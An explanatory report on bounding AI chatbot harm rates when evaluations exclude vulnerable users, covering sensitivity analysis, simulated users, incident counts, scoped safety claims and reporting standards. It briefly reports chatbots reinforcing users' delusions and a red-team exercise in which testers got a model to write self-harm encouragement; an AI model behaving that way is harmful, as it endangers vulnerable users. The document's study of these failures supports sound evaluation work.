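Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful when most of the population is missing. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced this problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so researchers could learn almost nothing from the results alone about how many people in the state had caught the virus. But people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so it was reasonable to assume that infection was no more common among the untested. Combining this assumption with a range for how often the tests missed infections,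 Manski and Molinari put the state's infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. This range is still very wide, but the assumption cut the upper bound almost in half.

The equivalent assumption is less useful in safety evaluations. Evaluators usually exclude people because they expect them to be at higher risk, so they can assume the excluded group's harm rate is at least as high as the measured one. In the example, this raises the lower bound from 0.196% to 0.2% and leaves the upper bound at 2.196%. To lower the upper bound, a developer needs evidence that the excluded group's rate is not very high, which is much harder to get.

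### Extending the results past a cutoff

Many exclusion criteria are cutoffs on a scale, such as a depression score. Evaluators can extend the pattern below the cutoff to people above it, but the estimate depends on the model they choose. In the invented test without highly vulnerable users, the harm rate is 0.5% for low vulnerability and 2% for medium. A model that adds 1.5 percentage points for each step predicts 3.5% for high vulnerability, while a model that multiplies the rate by four predicts 8%. Both fit the test results perfectly, but the overall harm rate is about 1.3% with the first model and 2% with the second.

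Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*. One of their examples is an HIV trial that admits only people whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is below a set level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the drug's effect varied with the count below that level, they could not tell from that alone how it varied above it. Zivich and colleagues propose estimating the effect from the trial where it has data, and from outside sources, such as studies of how the drug behaves in the body, where it does not.

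*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) takes a middle course between extending a single curve and allowing every possible rate, by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome can change as a characteristic changes. In an invented example, a chatbot trial excludes people who score 15 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, the harm rate at a score of 14 is 1%, and each additional point can change the rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The rate at a score of 20 is then between 0% and 4%. The trial data cannot confirm that limit, which would be wrong if harm jumps once a person starts planning suicide. The paper recommends using such a range even when the trial includes a few people at or above the cutoff, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a handful of cases.

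### Varying the unknown rate

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Manski and Molinari criticize the usual practice of trying several strong assumptions, none of which may be realistic. A developer who tries rates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% for the excluded group will see the overall rate barely change, but only because all three are close to the measured rate.

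It is more informative to start from the conclusion and calculate what would overturn it. Suppose the developer wants to say that the overall harm rate is below some limit. With q for the excluded share, the claim fails once the excluded group's rate reaches:

tipping point = (limit − (1 − q) × measured rate) / q

The table keeps the measured rate at 0.2%. All its numbers are invented.

| Claimed limit on the overall rate | Tipping point if 2% of users are excluded | Tipping point if 4% are excluded |
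|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.7% | 1.45% |
| 0.3% | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.2% |

A clinician who can't estimate how often a chatbot harms people with psychosis may still be able to say whether 2.7% is plausible. The claim of 0.25% looks fragile because it would fail if the excluded group's rate were only about 14 times the measured one. The claim of 1% would hold at a much higher rate. Doubling the excluded share roughly halves each tipping point, so the developer also needs a decent estimate of the group's size.

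In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for cases where unmeasured differences break exchangeability. A number called Λ (lambda) limits how many times more or less likely any outcome can be in the target population than among similar people in the trial. If Λ is 1, exchangeability holds, and as Λ grows the bounds widen toward the worst case. If the harm rate in the trial is 0.2%, a Λ of 5 allows a rate between 0.04% and 1% among similar people in the target population. The researchers suggest reporting the smallest Λ at which the treatment might have no effect.

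This method suits people who hide suicidal thoughts on a screening questionnaire and so look like low-risk participants. It doesn't cover people the questionnaire excluded, because it still requires every measured type of person to be in the trial. An evaluation with both problems needs a separate range for the excluded group.

### Simulated users

All these methods work better with some information about the people who weren't tested. Simulated users are an inexpensive source of it. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' replies as more concerning than replies to simulated healthy adults, and replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania scored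 worst. Therabot's developers had excluded people with active psychosis or bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania typically occurs.

This is good evidence that such exclusions can remove an outcome modifier, but it doesn't provide a harm rate for the excluded group. The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot toward an unsafe reply, and a conversation ended once they succeeded. The scores also rate how concerning the replies were from 1 to 10, and these ratings can't be converted into a share of people harmed.

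Clinicians rated 80% of the simulated conversations as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. But a plausible conversation may still differ from what a person with psychosis would write. *SimAI* (2026), which describes another system for simulating vulnerable users, acknowledges that mental health professionals finding its simulated patients realistic doesn't establish that the same psychological processes drive simulated and real patients.

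Simulated users can make an AI system look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Telling one model about these differences made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

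The error from simulating users varies with task difficulty, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from four countries, found that simulated users made an agent look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If simulation is least accurate for people who are underrepresented in data, it may also be inaccurate for the groups that evaluations exclude.

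People who barely hint at a crisis may be especially hard to simulate. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes simulated users that were told how suicidal to be and how openly to disclose it. Clinicians who read the conversations usually agreed with the intended level of risk, but their ratings of openness matched the instructions exactly in only a minority of cases. Most of the other openness ratings were off by one category. Developers can't assume that simulated users will disclose very little just because they were told to.

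### Transcripts and incident reports

Real transcripts avoid the problem of realism. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chat logs from 19 people who believed that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through announcements, personal referrals, journalists and a support organization. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 such users into 677 conversation histories and tests how newer chatbots respond to them. The chatbots still showed behaviors associated with delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs.

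These tests use the words of people most trials would miss, so they can show whether a new model repeats an old failure. But researchers chose the transcripts because something had gone wrong. Nobody knows how many similar users had long conversations without coming to harm, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate a harm rate for the bounds.

Incident reports have the same gap, with an additional one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count depends on how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how often someone notices and reports the harm. As a formula:

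reported incidents = users × harm rate × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot has a million users under 18, and there are 30 confirmed reports of harm, each to a different user in this group. The harm rate is then at least 0.003%. If people report 1 in 100 harms, the rate is 0.3%, and if they report 1 in 1,000, it is 3%. The count sets a lower bound, but any upper bound depends on a guess about how many harms are reported.

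Many chatbot trials, including Woebot's, admit only adults, so their data include no children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drawn from public databases that rely mostly on English-language reports. Such reports are more likely to cover sudden, alarming events than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Every account comes from a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than from a child. The reports are more useful for identifying which kinds of harm to test for than for estimating how common those harms are.

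### Checking outside knowledge

Agreement between simulations from different language models is a weak check, because the models may share the same errors about how people behave. Tigre and Souto recommend comparing simulations from different models, but only to reject bad ones. They want data from real people in each group that matters to the decision before anyone relies on a simulation. In one survey study they cite, simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 or higher overall but at only about 0.02 among political independents.

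Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tests with simulated users and having people repeat a smaller set, including both easy and hard tasks, to see whether the conclusions hold. If the excluded group can't take part even in the repeat tests, evaluators can borrow the design of the home-testing study by setting aside the results for a group they did test, such as users with moderate depression, predicting its harm rate from the outside source, and comparing the prediction with the observed rate. A large error would be a good reason to distrust the source, but a small one would be only modest support for it, since a simulation could work for moderate depression and fail for psychosis.

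The best check is a small, supervised study of the excluded group. In the example with 2% of users excluded, suppose 100 of the excluded users try the system and none come to harm. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their harm rate is about 3%, and the upper bound on the overall rate falls from 2.196% to about 0.26%. These bounds hold only if the 100 people are typical of the excluded group and staff count as harm every case in which they stepped in to prevent it.

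## How to state and adjust the safety claim

A developer may know the harm rate for some users and only bounds on it for others, yet make a single safety claim about all of them. An invented but typical example is "Clinical testing shows that our assistant is safe for people who need emotional support." Readers can't tell from this claim which version the developer tested, whether any participants were suicidal, or how often harm occurred.

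### The elements of a scoped claim

A claim that readers can check needs six elements:

1. the system version
2. the population tested
3. whom the developer excluded, and why
4. the target population
5. the assumption that connects the people tested to the target population
6. the harm rate, with its uncertainty

A product name may not be enough to identify a model's version. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but people using these models in Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on older versions with the same names. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month of release in its system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. Published scores can also change, so anyone quoting a score should give its date. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured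 the earlier run.

The version also includes the safeguards around the model, so a claim based on the Therabot trial, for example, should mention that staff supervised the conversations.

A safety claim should state what share of people were excluded and why. "We applied standard exclusion criteria" could describe the Emohaa trial, which turned away 5% of volunteers because of suicide risk, or a typical antidepressant trial, which would have turned away 78% of the patients in STAR\*D. The reason for an exclusion suggests whether the measured harm rate is too high or too low. For example, people excluded because of suicide risk probably have a higher harm rate than the participants, so the measured rate is probably too low.

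The connecting assumption is the easiest element to leave out, because the claim reads smoothly without it. This assumption is usually exchangeability, which a developer could state plainly: "We assume that people with the same depression score come to harm equally often, whether or not they would join a study." A clinician who thinks the people who refuse are sicker can then object.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a similar record, called a Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution would state its claim, the evidence, the limits, and what it would do if the evidence fails, such as permitting a narrower use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering earlier decisions. The paper's example of a well-supported claim is that software can detect diabetic eye disease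 in photographs of the retina. Good results on that task justify using the software for detection, but not for deciding on referral or treatment in a particular clinic. If the evidence gives only a range of possible values, the institution should check whether its decision would be justified across the whole range.

### One claim rewritten for three situations

Suppose the invented assistant's target population is adults who use it in English, 2% of whom have suicidal thoughts. Clinicians read four weeks of each participant's conversations and count the participant as harmed if any reply was likely to worsen their condition.

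In the first situation, the developer tests both groups and oversamples the smaller one. Harm occurs to 20 of 10,000 people without suicidal thoughts and 50 of 1,000 people with them. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.3%. The developer could write:

> Over four weeks, version 3.2 harms about 0.3% of adults who use it in English (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 0.4%). It harms 5% of users with suicidal thoughts (3.7% to 6.5%) and 0.2% of other users (0.1% to 0.3%). We tested 11,000 volunteers and turned no adult away. We assume that people who did not volunteer would fare the same as similar people who did.

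The revised claim no longer uses the word "safe", so readers can debate whether a 5% harm rate among suicidal users is acceptable. The answer depends on what would happen to those users without the assistant.

In the second situation, the developer excludes people with suicidal thoughts and tests only the other 10,000:

> Over four weeks, version 3.2 harms about 0.2% of adults without suicidal thoughts who use it in English (0.1% to 0.3%). We assume that similar people who did not volunteer would fare the same. We excluded volunteers with suicidal thoughts, because the assistant was unproven, and referred them to care. People with suicidal thoughts make up about 2% of our users, and we do not know how often the assistant harms them.

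If the developer needs a figure for all users, worst-case bounds put it between about 0.1% and 2.3%.

In the third situation, some users are adversaries who want the assistant to write messages urging another person to self-harm. The developer should keep them out of the average and add a claim about a named class of actor:

> These figures do not cover people who deliberately try to misuse the assistant. Twenty paid testers with experience defeating chatbot safeguards each spent 40 hours trying to make version 3.2 write messages that encourage self-harm, and three succeeded. People with more time or newer methods may succeed more often.

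Three of the 20 testers succeeded, a rate of 15% with a confidence interval from 3% to 38%. This rate applies to testers of this kind with 40 hours each, but it can't predict the success rate after release, because attackers adapt.

All three versions are too long for an advertisement. If there is room for only one more sentence, it should probably state the exclusion ("We have not tested it on people with suicidal thoughts"). Readers can't work that out, and stating it tells the people most affected that the result may not apply to them.

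### Reporting schemes

Several groups have published checklists or templates for this kind of information. The most thorough on populations is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. Under these guidelines, researchers define the target population, compare it with the people they enrolled, report every exclusion with counts and reasons, and list situations where readers should not apply the findings.

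The guidelines include a one-sentence template for reporting results, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The template ends with a statement that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template has probably gone beyond the study. The template has no blank for exclusions and is meant for the effect of AI access, so a developer reporting a harm rate would have to adapt it.

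*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that combines benchmark results with information about the benchmarks and models. Their review of 52 papers produced a checklist that includes a question about which populations a test represents poorly. The database has no separate field for this, only general ones such as "limitations" and "out-of-scope uses", and confidence intervals are optional.

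Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation their system checks for, or 3 of 28 fields. This figure probably understates how much benchmark authors disclose. The database had matching descriptive records for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no such record, regardless of what its authors had published elsewhere.

Two different schemes share the name BenchmarkCards. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a general template with entries for languages, limitations, unsuitable uses and differences between demographic groups. Card authors fill in only the sections they consider relevant. The example card for BBQ, a test of social bias, lists as a limitation that the test covers only certain kinds of bias and US English. Its entry for unsuitable uses, "Deploying models without addressing biases", does not identify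 which people the test leaves out.

In Raman and colleagues' version, for healthcare, the benchmark's designers answer factual questions about it once, and anyone planning to use the system then records whether each answer holds in their setting. For the medical scenarios in the study by Bean and colleagues, the designers would state that physicians wrote the questions and that each question contained all the necessary information. A company planning to offer the model to patients would answer "no" to the first statement and "partially" to the second. This is the clearest way to expose the connecting assumption, but none of the factual questions in the published example covers which patients are missing.

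Clinical researchers have older standards. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera et al., 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials. Researchers who follow it state the intended users, the version of the algorithm, and separate exclusion criteria for participants and for input data (whatever the system receives, such as an X-ray). *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* explains that listing the two kinds of exclusion separately helps readers recognize systems that work only in ideal conditions. For example, a chatbot trial might admit any adult but drop every conversation with a file attached, and a list of participant criteria alone would not show that.

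For diagnostic tests, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to report. Those that directly address spectrum bias include how researchers found participants, how severe the cases were, what other conditions the non-cases had, and a diagram of how many people remained at each stage. Such a diagram for the Sona classifier would show the roughly 233 benchmark conversations that counted as neither positive nor negative. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to AI. One new item covers whether the data have the mix of cases that researchers would expect in the test's intended population.

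The table compares the schemes on four of the elements.

| Scheme | Exclusions | Target population | Connecting assumption | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Yes, with counts and reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | Only as general limitations | Only through intended and unsuitable uses | No | Optional |
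| BenchmarkCards (Sokol and colleagues) | Only as general limitations | Only through intended and unsuitable uses | Optional | No |
| BenchmarkCards (Raman and colleagues) | No | Yes, from the organization using the system | Yes | No |
| CONSORT-AI (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, for people and inputs | Yes | Partly, in the discussion | Yes |
| STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues) | Yes, for people and inputs | Yes | Partly, in the discussion | Yes |

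Checklists improve reporting, but not by much unless someone enforces them. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* compares 39 articles that the journal *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, when the journal required STARD. The share of articles stating whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample rose from 56% to 93%, while the share giving eligibility criteria barely changed, from 82% to 85%. The requirement may not explain all of the increase, since there were so few articles and no comparison journal.

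Studies that report eligibility criteria can still omit other important details. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 97% of 74 ultrasound studies gave eligibility criteria, but the average study reported only about 20 of the 30 STARD items. Using a checklist doesn't guarantee a full report either. One team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blanks beside sample size, bias assessment and adverse events.

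### OpenAI's claims about its 2026 models

OpenAI's published claims contain some of the six elements. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists what that part of the overview states.

| Element | OpenAI's claim about higher-risk scenarios |
|---|---|
| System version | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol (July or August release not specified) |
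| Population tested | Challenging requests from real use and from human testers acting as adversaries |
| Exclusions | None mentioned |
| Target population | "Higher-risk scenarios", with a separate statement about users under 18 |
| Connecting assumption | None mentioned |
| Rate and uncertainty | "Significantly safer", with no number |

The overview refers readers to the full system card, where OpenAI warns that its benchmark of difficult conversations doesn't represent average traffic. But more people will read and quote the overview than the system card. Adding "on a set of difficult requests" to the claim would prevent the most likely misreading, that Astra is safer by some known amount for every vulnerable user.

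The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a broader claim. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Because this statement doesn't specify a class of attacker, it reads like a worst-case claim, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

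OpenAI was more precise in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), which identifies the two versions by date and puts the warning about unrepresentative error rates beside the results. The addendum's web version explains that the score is the share of replies that break none of the relevant content rules. On conversations about emotional reliance, that share rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The table of results still gives no confidence intervals and doesn't describe the users.

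### Restriction, staged release, monitoring and further study

Rewording the safety claim doesn't change the excluded group's harm rate. A developer can also restrict the system to the groups it tested, release it gradually, monitor the excluded group after release, or run a study of that group. How far anyone can enforce these measures depends on the product.

| Measure | Mental health app | General-purpose chatbot | Open-weight model |
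|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use to tested groups | Largely, by screening at sign-up | Partly, by detecting risk in conversations | No |
| Release in stages | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody can recall the copies |
| Monitor the excluded group | Yes, with consent | Partly, since logs rarely show outcomes | No |
| Study the excluded group | Yes, with volunteers | Yes, with volunteers | Yes, but users may alter the model |

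*Restriction* works for drugs through contraindications, the conditions listed on a label under which a patient should not take the drug. Doctors and pharmacists apply them, but many people in Ontario still received spironolactone without meeting its trial's criteria. A chatbot has no prescriber to screen its users. A mental health app can repeat the trial's screening questions at sign-up, although some people will lie and others will become suicidal later. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have to watch for signs of risk in every conversation.

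Suppose a company with 900 million weekly users tries to exclude the 0.15% who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Its classifier detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for this example). The company would shut out about 1.1 million people in the group and 9 million outside it, and would still miss 270,000. Many of those it shut out would lose a source of help when they needed it most.

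A milder restriction changes how the system behaves instead of who may use it. Woebot offered helplines to users its classifier flagged, and OpenAI says Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18. A false alarm then does the user much less harm. The weakest restriction is a line in the terms of use saying the product is not for people in crisis, which narrows the stated target population without changing the deployment population.

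*Staged release* is easier to enforce, because a company that runs its own model decides which accounts get it. If it picks the accounts at random, the first stage will include the kinds of people a trial would have excluded. But even a first stage of a million users would include only about 1,500 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If none of them came to harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their harm rate at 0.2%. If the true rate were 10%, about 150 of them would be harmed during the stage, without the consent or clinical support that a trial provides. It is therefore better to start with a supervised study when the developer already suspects a high rate.

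Raman and colleagues propose evaluating a model in stages before release. The developer first identifies which of a benchmark's assumptions fail in the planned setting, then collects real users' messages and retests the model on them. The developer studies what people do with the model's advice only if the model does well on those messages. This order avoids the expense of running a trial on a model that fails on patients' own descriptions of their symptoms.

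*Monitoring* worked for spironolactone in Scotland because a cheap blood test showed rising potassium before it reached a harmful level. Chat logs contain no comparable early sign of harm. Monitoring is most useful when the company decides in advance which result would lead it to restrict the system or withdraw the claim, because otherwise it can explain away bad results each month.

*A study of the excluded group* is the only one of these measures designed to find out what happened to those people. Nobody can force them to take part, but a regulator could make the study a condition for advertising the product to them. The main difficulty is that developers often retire a model before researchers publish a trial of it. Short studies, repeated for each major version, would suit chatbots better than one long trial.

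### Legal requirements

The EU's AI Act contains most of the relevant duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide whom to hire. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It also covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's purpose and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

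These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Even then, they may not apply to the chatbots that most people in crisis use. The classification depends largely on the purpose the provider gives a system, and a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because some users treat it as a therapist. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, but these do not require a representative sample of users.

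American law has a similar gap. Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends mainly on the software's intended use, so a company that offers a chatbot to treat depression faces requirements that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can avoid. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorized any.

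The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has guidance that applies more broadly, but it is voluntary, and nobody can penalize developers for ignoring it. It recommends that organizations demonstrate a system's validity before deployment, document their assumptions, and respond when people use the system outside the conditions in which it was validated. A developer who followed it would have to consider the people in crisis who use a general-purpose chatbot.

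### Would strict rules backfire?

One argument against strict rules is that they would keep useful systems from people who need them. Testing every group takes years, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that detecting whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Many people with depression have no therapist, so a delay can harm them too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

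This is a good argument against requiring data on every group before release, but a scoped claim doesn't require such data. For an untested group, the developer can write "We do not know how often it harms them." Developers can also admit ignorance and still release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Whether that was wise depends on how well the safeguards work.

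The other argument is that precise rules reward vague claims. A developer who admits to a 5% harm rate among suicidal users looks worse and is easier to sue than a competitor who writes "safe". Developers already leave out details when reporting is voluntary. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside group had published results. The outside groups supplied on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

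A voluntary scheme probably can't remove this incentive, but a regulator or a large customer could, by requiring all six elements and treating a missing element as worse than an unflattering one. A claim that said only "safe" would then rank below one that reported a 5% harm rate, because it would be incomplete.

Developers could still respond by narrowing the target population until only the safest users remain. In the earlier invented test of 1,000 users, the chatbot harmed 0.5% of low-vulnerability users, who make up 60% of the deployment population. After weighting, the rate for all users was 2.3%. A developer could truthfully publish the 0.5% and name the group it describes. The rules should therefore also require developers to report what share of actual users the claim covers, which in this case would show readers that it leaves out 40%.
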